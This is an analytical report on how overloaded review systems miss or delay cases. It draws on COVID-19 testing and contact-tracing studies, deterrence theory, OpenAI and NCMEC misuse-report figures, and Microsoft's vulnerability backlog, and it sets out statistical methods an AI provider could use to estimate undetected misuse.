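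England confirmed about 232,000 cases up to mid-June. Wider testing would have found an estimated 335,000, or 45% more (98% interval 19% to 81%). This estimate assumes that people died about a week after their test. The estimated increase is 86% if the gap was two weeks and 135% if it was three.

Detection was poor throughout the wave's growth, but it improved because testing had started at such a low level. Nightingale and colleagues estimate that England detected about 7% of infections at the start of March, 11% at the end of the month and 25% to 30% from late April.

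Comparisons between places are mixed too. In most English regions, areas with more confirmed cases detected a smaller share of their infections, perhaps because they had run out of tests, but in London and the North they tended to detect a larger share. The local estimates are rough, and range from under 7% in Leicester to 96% in Gloucester, where the interval extends to an impossible 110%.

### Waves in which detection improved

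The United States provides stronger evidence that detection does not always worsen as cases rise. Chitwood, Russi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020*, estimated infections in every state from reported cases and deaths. In the median state, the authorities detected 13.2% of infections between March and May 2020. From September to the end of the year, the national average detection rate ranged from 24% to 35%.

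Infections were far more widespread by November and December, when forty-five states had their highest daily infection rates of the year. Most states therefore detected a larger share of infections at their peak than in spring. The detected share dipped in July and August, but most states had less transmission in summer, so the dip does not fit a simple overload explanation either.

These estimates depend on the assumed share of infected people who die. A higher assumed fatality rate implies fewer infections for the same number of deaths, and therefore better detection. The state figures are also very uncertain. Still, a constant error in the fatality rate over the year would shift all the figures in the same direction, and could hardly make a fall look like a doubling.

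England had a more direct check, which did not rely on deaths or hospital admissions. For the REACT-1 survey, researchers invited a random sample of people registered with family doctors and sent swabs to those who agreed to take part, whether or not they felt ill. They ran 19 rounds between May 2020 and March 2022, with 95,000 to 175,000 participants in each. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* (Eales, Haw and colleagues, 2023) compared the results with the cases that England's testing programme found.

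The ascertainment estimate depends on converting the share of positive swabs into a number of new infections. The conversion assumes that a swab detects 79% of infections and that people test positive for 14 days on average. If 1% of swabs are positive, about 1.27% of people are infected, and a fourteenth of them, or 0.09% of the population, caught the virus that day. In a population of 56 million, that is about 51,000 new infections. A testing programme that finds 17,000 of them has an ascertainment of about a third.

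Eales and colleagues estimated ascertainment, the share of infections detected, at 28.3% for May to December 2020, 57.6% for the first half of 2021 and 33.8% for September 2021 to March 2022. It rose sharply between May and July 2021, while the Delta variant was spreading fast, but fell sharply in the same country during the much larger Omicron waves that winter.

The researchers suggest that Omicron may have saturated the testing system, and rapid tests did run short in December 2021 and January 2022. For Delta, they suggest that more infected people had symptoms or that more people were using rapid tests at home. Some of the change could also come from the method, since a new variant or vaccination may alter how long people test positive. REACT-1 also did not run for most of December 2020, so it missed that month's peak.

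The studies suggest that detection depends on how load compares with capacity. American states and England expanded testing faster than infections grew in 2020, and detection improved. Czech tracers in autumn 2020, and probably English testers during Omicron, could not expand fast enough. A provider that enters a surge while still building its review team might detect a growing share of misuse, as England did with infections in March 2020, and still miss most of it.

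### How missed cases add to the load

In an epidemic, unlike in a simple queue, falling behind creates more work. Health workers test people, trace the contacts of those who are infected and ask them to isolate. If the workers fall behind, the people they miss infect others, who then need testing and tracing too.

*Contact tracing efficiency, transmission heterogeneity, and accelerating COVID-19 epidemics* (Gardner and Kilpatrick, 2021) calculates the share of contacts that tracers reach as the number they can call in a day divided by the number who need a call. This is the coverage ratio from patent and alert review, applied to phone calls. If a city of 100,000 has 15 tracers who each call 12 contacts a day, and each case has ten contacts, the tracers can keep up with 18 new cases a day. At 36 cases a day they reach half the contacts, and at 180 they reach a tenth. In the model, the reproduction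 number rises as this share falls, so the epidemic speeds up once cases exceed the tracers' capacity.

Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, modelled a country the size of Germany in which each undetected person infects 1.8 others and each isolated person 0.36. In a simplified calculation with these numbers, if the authorities isolated a share *s* of infected people from the start, each infected person would infect an average of 1.8(1 − *s*) + 0.36*s* others. The outbreak shrinks only if this average is below 1, which requires *s* to be above about 56%. Once cases outgrow testing and tracing capacity and *s* drops below that level, the outbreak grows, which pushes *s* down further.

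In their full model, Contreras and colleagues added a sudden influx of 4,000 undetected cases, as when holidaymakers return from abroad. Tracers contained the outbreak if they could keep up with 718 detected cases a day, but the outbreak grew out of control if they could keep up with only 470. They could manage a single influx of about 3,300 cases, but the second overwhelmed them when influxes came every six weeks, and the third did when they came every three months.

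Models differ on how suddenly control is lost. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues, 2021) models a population of ten million with a limit of 1,000 tests a day. The outbreak stops if other measures bring the reproduction number, excluding the effect of testing, just below 2.5, but slightly weaker measures let about half the population become infected. In the model, cases grow faster than exponentially once more people need tests than can get them. Cases in Italy's second wave grew this way for a period while the share of positive tests rose, which fits the model, though changes in behaviour could also have sped up the epidemic.

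Heidecke, Fuhrmann and Barbarossa (2024), in *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine*, assume a gradual decline instead. If *c* is the number of contacts to trace each day and Ω is the most that tracers can handle, the share they reach is

Ω / (*c*^*p* + Ω^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where *p* reflects how easily the authorities can move staff to where they are needed. With *p* = 2, tracers reach 89% of contacts at half load, 71% at full load and 45% at double load. They start to miss contacts well before they reach their limit, because some districts are overwhelmed while others have time to spare. With a higher *p*, they keep up for longer and then fall behind more abruptly. A well-run team may therefore give less warning before it fails.

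In Heidecke and colleagues' model, late improvements to contact tracing also helped less. They combined somewhat stricter contact limits with an increase in the share of infected contacts that tracing could identify, from 65% to 100%. At about 1,500 detected cases a day, the combination reversed the epidemic's growth. At about 20,000 a day, the better tracing had almost no effect because tracers had no time to follow up the extra contacts. Gardner and Kilpatrick similarly found that moving tracers to places with an intermediate load helped most.

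All four models have the feedback built in, so they can show what it would do but not how strong it was in practice. The studies of real epidemics found that the share of infections detected fell in some waves, but did not measure how many further infections the missed cases caused.

### When more offences make each one safer

Crime can produce a similar feedback without contagion. If police and courts can handle only so many offences, each additional offence lowers the chance of punishment for all the others, which may tempt more people to offend. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, Kleiman (2005) describes this as swamping the enforcement system and compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers.

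Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer later developed the argument in a paper on the dynamics of deterrence. Kleiman's 2009 Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, illustrates it with a game. Al and Bob can each follow a rule, which costs $10, or break it and risk a $15 penalty. The authorities can punish only one violation per round. If only one of them breaks the rule, he is sure to pay $15, so he would do better to comply. If both break it, each has a one-in-two chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of complying.

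Al moves first. He knows that if he breaks the rule, Bob will too, so he breaks it, and the round ends with two violations and one punishment. If the authorities could punish both, neither would break the rule and nobody would need punishing. They can get the same result with no extra capacity by announcing that if both offend, they will punish Al. Al then complies, so Bob is certain to be punished if he offends, and he complies too.

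At these prices, breaking the rule pays whenever the chance of punishment is below two thirds. In the example of an AI provider with 1,200 reviews a day, a tenfold rise in misuse cut the share of misusers caught from 80% to 53%. If misusers weighed their options as Al and Bob do, and knew these odds, the surge would lead to still more misuse.

Real offenders may not respond rationally to the threat of punishment. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), limits the claim to offenders who are "sufficiently deterrable". Kleiman calls perfect rationality a poor model for many offenders, who may be impulsive or badly informed, and a threat they don't notice cannot deter them. He cites a probation programme called HOPE and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point as signs that concentrated enforcement is feasible, but neither tests whether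 an overloaded system leads to more offences.

### How far the comparison with AI misuse holds

The comparison with epidemics holds best for limited capacity, since misuse reviewers and contact tracers both need a certain amount of time per case. The differences mostly favour the AI provider, which can automate more of the work and sometimes deal with a whole campaign at once, while tracers have to reach people one at a time.

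Misuse and infections are less alike in how they grow. Infections tend to grow exponentially because each one causes others, and health authorities can see the growth speed up. Misuse can jump when a single large operator starts a campaign, which resembles the holidaymakers in Contreras and colleagues' model more than the autumn rise in Czech cases. It may also stay flat for months. The Czech contrast between linear capacity and exponential cases applies to a provider only if misuse of its systems also grows exponentially.

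The analogy between epidemics and AI misuse is weakest on contagion, because a misuser who goes undetected does not turn other users into misusers. Missed cases can still lead to more misuse if misusers share a way around the classifier, resell access or use the proceeds of fraud to open more accounts, but nobody has measured how often a missed case leads to others. Without that number, the tipping points in epidemic models can't be applied to AI misuse.

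Missed misusers can also stay active longer than missed patients. An infected person stops spreading the virus within a couple of weeks, whereas a fraud operation can continue until someone stops it. This makes each miss more harmful, but it also gives the provider more chances to catch the same operator later.

Epidemics also slow because people become immune and many change their behaviour when they hear that cases are rising, as Spaniards did before their lockdown. Misusers have no such reason to hold back. The nearest equivalent to immunity is a fix to the model or classifier that blocks a method for every account at once, and a provider can apply one much faster than a country can vaccinate.

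Most patients want to know whether they are infected, although Contreras and colleagues assume that a fifth of people with symptoms avoid tests. Unlike a virus, a misuser can learn how detection works and rewrite a prompt until the classifier lets it through. During a surge of misuse, classifier sensitivity may therefore fall while reviewers run out of hours, and the two causes of missed incidents would be hard to separate.

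Deterrence may be a better model than contagion for this part of the problem, but it depends on misusers perceiving the risk of detection. A misuser sees a refusal immediately but cannot see the review queue. An operator with thousands of accounts could still estimate the risk from how long they last, which someone with a single account could not do. Penalties are also often low. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days of the ban, so even certain detection might not have deterred it.

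The Czech method depends mainly on severe cases that nobody can miss, and AI misuse has few of these. Someone who loses money to a scam may never learn that AI wrote the messages, and a weapons project may cause no visible harm for years. Nobody knows what share of misuse causes harm that an outsider would report and trace to a particular model, so a provider could use the formula only for narrow kinds of misuse where it can estimate that share.

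Severe cases are also an imperfect guide in epidemics. Steinegger and colleagues chose not to use intensive care admissions because Spanish hospitals seem to have changed whom they admitted when beds ran short. Přibylová and colleagues note that many hospital patients in the Omicron period had the virus but were not there because of it. A provider that relied on outside reports would have the same problem if police or victims reported less, or differently, during a surge.

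A random survey like REACT-1 avoids this problem and suits a provider better, at least if the provider stores conversations and is allowed to have people read them. But misuse is so rare that even a large sample would contain few cases. If 100 in a million accounts are misusing a service, a sample of 150,000 accounts contains about 15 misusers, which is too few to tell a moderate fall in detection from chance. A survey of 150,000 people would find about 1,500 infections if 1% of people were infected.

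## What happened to AI-related report queues as volume rose

Without a random survey of conversations, outsiders have to judge AI misuse monitoring largely by what happens to its queues. When a queue gets too long, reviewers may never find some cases, find them late, or work harder for the same result. There is stronger public evidence of delay and extra work than of cases that were never found.

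### OpenAI's chat reviewers

The most direct account is *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a journalistic investigation supported by the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds reporting. It describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

The damage is mainly delay, and how much this matters depends on the case. Reaching a fraud ring a week late gives its operator another week of business, but if reviewers are a day late in reading messages from someone who plans to kill that evening, they are too late to help prevent it.

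The investigation is good evidence that the team is overloaded, but weaker evidence that growing volume made detection worse, because a team that had always been too small would also read chats too late. Showing a decline would require comparing the share of serious chats that reviewers reached in time when ChatGPT was smaller with the share they reach in time now.

A small team could never read everything. According to OpenAI data cited in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people a week. At six minutes per person, the review time assumed for the example provider, reading their chats would take 135,000 hours a week, the full-time work of about 3,400 people.

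ChatGPT conversations with people in despair indicate how much distressing material surrounds the few conversations in which a user plans to hurt someone else. People in despair are not misusing ChatGPT, and most of them need a good answer more than they need a reviewer. Another 100 million users like the present ones would add 150,000 people in despair a week.

OpenAI missed some problems because of the scope of its monitoring, not because of overload. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, and did not see the scale of the disturbing conversations. Doubling the number of investigators would have done little to help, because nobody had asked them to look for such conversations.

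### Police referrals and the Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI has published one figure for referrals to law enforcement, the last stage of its monitoring. On October 30, 2026, it said it had made over 200 in the third quarter of that year. As Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company gave no figures for earlier quarters for comparison. It also did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, or how many led to arrests.

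Two hundred referrals a quarter is a little over two a day, or one for every 4.5 million weekly users. Writing up two cases a day is unlikely to strain a company of OpenAI's size. Most of the work must be in picking those two out of everything the classifiers flag, and the referral count does not measure how well the company does that.

OpenAI says the referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories in support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. His lawyer says he is innocent, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation.

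The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13, which puts his arrest at around June 20. If so, OpenAI made the referral before the third quarter began, and the case is not one of the 200. It is also hard to tell from this case how quickly the monitoring works, because he allegedly discussed the plans over two months and OpenAI could have noticed at any point. The information then had to pass through two governments, each with its own workload.

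In early 2027, OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports, covering July to December 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" but has not listed any metrics. Readers could not detect overload from a referral total alone. They would also need monthly counts of chats flagged by OpenAI's systems and chats reviewed by staff, along with the typical time from a user's message to a decision.

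Future totals may be even harder to interpret. ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a chat automatically takes no reviewer time and may stop some conversations before they become explicit enough for a referral. Referrals could therefore fall even if reviewers miss no more cases than before.

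Spare capacity doesn't guarantee that a warning reaches the police. Before the 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account but did not tell the police. The company says the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI dispute how it reached that decision.

In either version of events, OpenAI acted on the flag, so it was not lost in a queue. The ban would even appear as a success in a chart of enforcement. If the company made a mistake, it was in the rule for referrals or in how people applied it, and a larger team under the same rule might well have made the same decision.

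OpenAI's stated criteria for referring cases to the police are now fairly broad. According to its April 2026 statement on community safety, a risk can count as imminent and credible even if the user does not spell out a target, means and timing. A broad rule produces more referrals from the same alerts than a narrow one, so even if OpenAI published its referral counts for earlier years, a rise could come from a change in the rule. A broad rule also gives the police more uncertain cases to investigate, and their time is limited too.

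It can be hard to tell whether a team closed a case because the evidence was weak or because it lacked time. A team that is short of time may start to demand stronger evidence before it escalates a case, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. Reviewers would then record that a closed case did not meet the threshold, whether they had weighed it carefully or were trying to get through the queue. A second reviewer could check for this by judging a random sample of closed cases from busy and quiet weeks, without knowing which weeks they came from.

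### Why OpenAI's child-exploitation reports rose 79-fold

Longer data series exist for reports of child sexual abuse material, because companies send all such reports to NCMEC through its CyberTipline. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives OpenAI's figures for the first halves of 2024 and 2025. The figures cover both uploads of this material and requests for it.

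| | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC | 947 | 75,027 | 79-fold |
| Pieces of content | 3,252 | 74,559 | 23-fold |
| Pieces per report | 3.4 | 1.0 | |

Part of the 79-fold increase in reports came from OpenAI including less content in each one. An average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025. At the 2024 average, OpenAI would have filed roughly 22,000 reports instead of 75,000. The 23-fold rise in content is therefore the better measure of how much more the company found.

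OpenAI attributed the increase to growth and added review capacity. ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, so the amount of content reported per user still rose roughly sixfold. Extra reviewers, better detection, new ways to upload images, and more abuse could each explain some of that rise, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

If additional reviewers led to more reports, as OpenAI says, then some abuse in early 2024 went unreported, or was at least reported late, because there were too few people to review it. Detection would then have been worse when volume was low and improved as volume rose, much as it did with COVID-19 testing in England in 2020. But OpenAI may also have hired ahead of its growth and never had much of a backlog. Its figures for alerts awaiting review in 2024 would settle the question.

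An overloaded team's report count can stay flat however much abuse there is, so outside observers shouldn't necessarily read a steep rise as bad news. If OpenAI's reports had stayed at about 950 while its user base quadrupled, observers would have had more reason to suspect that the company was missing cases.

### Amazon's million false reports

NCMEC received a flood of AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon. Before using billions of publicly available items to train its AI models, Amazon scanned them for images and videos that matched known abuse material, then removed and reported the matches. According to Amazon, this scan led to 1,098,047 CyberTipline reports that year. Human reviewers later found that 99.60% of the reports were false positives. They confirmed 4,376, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

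The precision of these reports was therefore 0.4%, or one true report in 251. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg, which broke the story in January 2026, that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" for matching, which yields many false positives. Amazon believes it over-reported so as not to miss anything. This had the same kind of effect as lowering a classifier's threshold, except that most of the extra work fell to another organization.

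Amazon's photo storage service, Amazon Photos, also checks uploads against known abuse images, but its process is more careful because people verify the matches. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025. Only about 22,000 of the reports that Amazon and its subsidiaries filed that year, or 2%, came from outside the training-data scan.

The surge in AI-related reports took a long time to explain. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied AI-generated abuse material, describes how the surge misled the public. Amazon's AI division filed an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and over 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. Amazon's total for 2025 implies an average of about 3,900 a day in the second half.

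Companies that report to NCMEC can tick a box marked "Generative AI". Under NCMEC's guidance, a tick means the file itself is believed to be AI-generated, but companies also tick the box when someone types a request for abuse material or tries to upload a known abuse image to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it for material in its training data. A July 2025 New York Times article, with a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The press release for a Senate bill cited the article. According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

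NCMEC could not have corrected this from the reports alone. It told Pfefferkorn that they did not include the file, its hash (digital fingerprint), or any information about where Amazon had found it. NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only about a week before. For a year, its queue therefore had a precision of 0.4%, which it had no way to measure. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending useless reports, and NCMEC for the ambiguous form and for not making the problem public sooner.

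Amazon's retraction cut NCMEC's AI-linked total for 2025 from 1.5 million to just over 400,000. Subtracting Amazon's reports from each half-year total gives a rough estimate of how many reports everyone else made.

| Period | AI-linked reports as first counted | From Amazon's AI division | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 67,000 | up to 31,000 | 36,000 or more |
| First half of 2025 | 485,000 | 380,000 | 105,000 |
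| Second half of 2025 | about 1,015,000 | about 718,000 | about 300,000 |

(The figures for the second half are what remains after subtracting the first half from the year, so they are only as exact as the rounded totals. For 2024, it is unclear how many of the division's reports NCMEC counted as AI-linked.)

Reports from companies other than Amazon apparently almost tripled between the two halves of 2025. The false surge had inflated the total and hidden this rise, which may have been real. The rise is uncertain because these companies also ticked the box for different reasons. The head of the CyberTipline told Bloomberg that, Amazon aside, AI-related reports in 2025 came in "really, really small volumes". That is hard to reconcile with 400,000 reports, unless the phrase referred to most companies individually.

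The case clearly shows extra work for NCMEC's staff. Spending one minute on each of Amazon's scanning reports would have taken 18,300 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for ten people, or over four hours for every true report. Staff may have spent much less. The reports came through a separate Amazon account and contained nothing to investigate, and NCMEC can match duplicates and flag urgent reports. All of this would have made it easier to keep the scanning reports separate from urgent cases.

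The 4,376 reports that were true were also delayed, because NCMEC could not act on them until Amazon had reviewed the material and supplied the web addresses. Amazon had found these images on the public web, so anyone might have kept viewing them in the meantime.

It is unknown whether NCMEC or the police missed other children because of the flood of reports. Neither Amazon nor Pfefferkorn says how many of the reports reached a police unit, or what officers did with them. A report with no file or hash gives an officer little to pursue, so the police may have lost less time than one would expect from the total. A vague report that names an actual user could do more harm, because an officer would have to investigate before finding out it was worthless.

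Amazon says it improved its detection in 2026 and substantially reduced the false positive rate. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of modernizing the CyberTipline over several years, but that reports would still be only as good as the information companies chose to include. Detection is likely to spread to more companies. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new tool for finding abuse material and announced support for police investigators in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Investigators will probably need that support, because every company that starts scanning adds reports that someone has to follow up.

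### Security flaws at Microsoft

Software companies have a similar queue of security flaw reports. AI has caused much of the recent surge in these reports, though they are not about AI misuse. A skilled person has to decide whether each one is true. Microsoft now receives about 10,000 a month, a tenfold rise. Disproving a false report takes about an hour.

Report quality improved as volume rose, with the share of reports that had nothing to fix falling from 42% to 24%. If those rates applied before and after the tenfold rise, Microsoft's reviewers went from seeing 420 reports with nothing to fix and 580 with real flaws each month to seeing 2,400 with nothing to fix and 7,600 with real flaws.

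Disproving the empty reports alone would take 2,400 hours a month, or about 15 people's full-time work. The number of real flaws also increased thirteenfold, faster than total reports, which is the opposite of what happened at NCMEC. This creates a different problem, because Microsoft has to repair the real flaws, and a repair usually takes much longer than an hour.

Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, saw a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in mid-May 2026 about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had given selected organizations early access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. About 50 Microsoft employees were using the model, and it found flaws faster than the company could fix them.

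In April, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical flaws first, start on the important ones in August, and then turn to about 300 moderate ones. The documents did not mention low-severity flaws.

At the same meeting, a manager said the rest of the world would catch up by May 31. If so, a flaw rated important that Mythos found in April would stay open for more than two months after attackers could find it too, and one rated moderate would stay open longer. A four-month wait might have been acceptable when only a rare expert could find such flaws. Mythos added to the queue, and once others had similar tools, Microsoft would have less time to fix each flaw before it became unsafe to leave open.

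Microsoft fixed more flaws as the load rose. It released patches for over 200 flaws in June, which experts called a record, and for over 600 on July 14. Only seven of the July flaws were of low or moderate severity, but attackers were already exploiting one of those seven. A lower rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a flaw can wait, though this one case doesn't show how often attackers use minor flaws.

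Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, told ProPublica that an attacker can chain four low-level flaws into the equivalent of a severe one. Microsoft replied that it has long taken chaining into account and may reconsider how it treats lower ratings. Misuse reviewers face a comparable difficulty with decomposition attacks.

Microsoft became far better at detecting flaws, but it has more work and repairs are delayed. It does have a record of each flaw it has postponed. An AI provider with a backlog of unread alerts is worse off because it does not know which of them matter. Microsoft's main delay is in repairing flaws, which takes far longer than confirming them, whereas an AI provider's is in working out what a user was doing, after which it can ban the account in seconds.

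The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles incoming reports, had long been understaffed before Mythos, according to ProPublica. Former employees said the company regarded security repairs as a cost and preferred to put its best engineers on new products. Microsoft says it has invested heavily in people and in AI tools for sorting reports. It also expects that the volume "will not be plateauing for a bit".

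The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of publicly known flaws, is under the same pressure. Its analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to newly published flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database, fell far behind in early 2024. By March 2025 it was processing new entries at roughly its old pace again, but submissions had grown by 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing. If the old pace had just matched the old volume, it would now leave about a quarter of new entries unprocessed.

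Anyone can still read the basic description of a published flaw while its entry waits to be processed. But many companies use severity scores to decide what to fix, so some that rely on the database may overlook a flaw it has not scored yet.

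## Estimating how many cases are missed or late during a surge

A provider that confirms 1,200 cases of misuse in a month cannot tell from that number whether it caught 20% of 6,000 cases or 6% of 20,000. If misuse doubles while the share of cases the provider catches halves, the count stays the same.

Health agencies have the same difficulty. The World Health Organization declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, in August 2024. *Global mpox outbreak dynamics during and after the 2024–2026 public health emergency* (Akem, 2026) found that the weekly rate of confirmed cases in Africa then jumped to about 2.7 times what the earlier trend implied. The virus was already spreading faster, but health workers were probably also looking harder for it. Akem could not separate the two effects, partly because there were no consistent testing figures.

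A provider can learn more about missed and late cases from its existing records, reports of harm from third parties, a second detector, test cases or a random sample of traffic. The methods that take less work generally depend on stronger assumptions.

### Warning signs in existing records

Review software usually logs how many alerts arrive, how long each one waits and what reviewers decide. These records can show that reviewers have fallen behind, but not how many cases the provider missed. The table gives three of the figures for the example provider that can handle 1,200 reviews a day.

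| Situation | Confirmed share of alerts reviewed | Cases confirmed a day | Alerts added to the backlog a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 7.4% | 80 | 0 |
| Misuse up tenfold | 44% | 533 | 600 |
| Ordinary use up tenfold | 0.8% | 10 | 8,880 |
| Both up tenfold | 7.4% | 89 | 9,600 |

When misuse and ordinary use both grow tenfold, the backlog is the only sign of the problem. A flat count of confirmed cases while traffic rises is therefore a reason to suspect that reviewers are at capacity, although it could also mean that misuse has not grown. Comparing the count with the staff schedule helps to tell which is true. If reviewers are the limit, confirmed cases drop on weekends and holidays, when fewer people work, even if traffic does not.

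A surge in misuse alone raises the confirmed share to 44%. A manager may take this as good news even though, if reviewers pick alerts at random, 44% of the alerts they never open are also true, or about 270 a day. The share can fall because of extra harmless traffic, a lower threshold or tired reviewers who dismiss true cases. An outside body can calculate the share only if it can check the reports it receives, and NCMEC could not check Amazon's.

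The age of the oldest unreviewed alert measures the backlog in days. This figure is easy to distort. If staff close every alert older than a week without opening it, the figure immediately drops to seven days. A provider that uses it should also count the alerts that staff closed unopened.

Time per review is ambiguous too. A drop from six minutes to four may mean that reviewers are rushing, or that they have recognized a campaign and know what to look for. Rechecking some of the quick decisions more slowly would show which explanation is right.

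### Working back from severe outcomes

Some misuse ends in harm that a victim or the police report and trace to the provider's model. These severe outcomes can come to light even if the provider never noticed the account, so they can take the place of hospital patients in the Czech formula for missed infections:

P(detected) = P(detected | severe) × P(severe) / P(severe | detected)

Suppose a provider detects 1,000 cases in a normal month. Fifty cases have severe outcomes, and the provider had detected 20 of those beforehand. In a surge month, it detects 1,200 cases. This time 200 cases have severe outcomes, and it had detected 24 of those beforehand. Based on earlier research, the provider believes that 1% of all cases, detected or not, have severe outcomes.

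| | Normal month | Surge month |
|---|---|---|
| Cases detected | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Severe cases | 50 | 200 |
| Severe cases detected beforehand | 20 (40%) | 24 (12%) |
| Share of detected cases that were severe | 2% | 2% |
| Ascertainment | 0.40 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 20% | 0.12 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 6% |
| Implied number of cases | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Detections rose by a fifth, but ascertainment fell from 20% to 6% because the number of cases quadrupled.

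The 1% is the weak point, since a provider has no nationwide screening program to check it against, but an error in it matters less for comparisons. If the true share were 2% in both months, ascertainment would have fallen from 40% to 12%, which is the same proportional drop. Přibylová and colleagues compared Czech regions this way, assuming that infected people were equally likely to need a hospital in each. A provider could do the same with products or languages.

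The comparison fails if the surge changes the share of severe cases. Suppose professional fraudsters cause the surge and 4% of that month's cases are severe. The 200 severe cases then imply only 5,000 cases in total, so ascertainment is 24%, which is a slight improvement instead of a collapse.

In the Czech data, the Alpha variant raised the risk of hospitalization by about 25%. A change of that size would turn the provider's 6% into 7.5%, and the fall would still be obvious. The severe share would have to more than triple to explain the whole fall. An increase that large is unlikely for a virus within a month but quite possible for misuse, because one large operator can change the mix of cases overnight.

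Mpox shows how hard it can be to tell better detection from milder disease. In the eastern provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 0.13% of reported cases were fatal, compared with 2.12% elsewhere in the country. Akem thinks that health workers in the closely monitored east found more of the mild cases. If the disease were equally deadly everywhere, the east would have detected about 16 times as large a share of its cases as the rest of the country. But a different strain, which may be milder, was common in the east.

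The provider had detected 40% of severe cases beforehand in the normal month and 12% in the surge. This comparison requires no assumption about severity, and severe cases are arguably the ones that matter most.

Banning a fraudster may prevent the severe outcomes used to estimate total cases, whereas detecting an infection rarely keeps the patient out of the hospital. Suppose that bans in the normal month prevented half of the severe outcomes among detected accounts. Without the bans, there would have been 70 severe cases instead of 50, which implies 7,000 cases in total and an ascertainment of 14% rather than 20%. If bans came too late to prevent anything during the surge, ascertainment actually fell from 14% to 6%.

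Severe outcomes also take time to surface. Czech hospitals reported several days late at some peaks, and a fraud victim may take months to come forward. If the provider has heard of only half the severe outcomes when it calculates the figure for the surge month, it gets 12% instead of 6%.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and making a second catch. If 10% of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch probably took 10% of the fish. The method is known as capture-recapture. If the first catch has *n*₁ members, the second has *n*₂ and *m* are in both, the estimated total is

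*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

A provider can estimate how many cases it misses by comparing the cases its classifier flags with those its users report. Suppose reviewers confirm 600 cases that the classifier flagged and 200 that users reported, with 60 cases on both lists. The classifier found 30% of the cases that users reported. If it also found 30% of the rest, the total is 600 / 0.30, or 2,000 cases. The provider knows of 740, or 37% of the estimated total.

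This works only if the two detectors are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice, the classifier and users both tend to catch blatant misuse more often. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 cases are blatant and 1,000 are subtle. The classifier catches 50% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, while users report 18% and 2%. The lists still contain 600 and 200 cases, but 92 cases are now on both. This larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate to about 1,300, roughly a third below the true total.

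If reviewers can tell the two types apart, they can apply the formula to each separately. The estimate is 500 × 180 / 90 = 1,000 for blatant cases and 100 × 20 / 2 = 1,000 for subtle ones. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of only two cases, and an overlap of three would lower it to 667.

Quick bans have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. If the classifier gets an account banned within minutes, users have no time to report it, so the overlap is too small. Reducing the overlap from 60 to 30 would double the estimate to 4,000.

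A less obvious error is that the estimate falls as reviewers fall behind. Suppose they get through only half the accounts on the lists, chosen at random. They confirm 300 cases from the classifier and 100 from users, with 30 on both, and the formula gives 1,000 instead of the 2,000 it would give after a full review. An account that nobody reviews is missing from both lists of confirmed cases, so the lists are no longer independent. The provider can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of each list and scaling up the results, or by having separate teams review the two lists.

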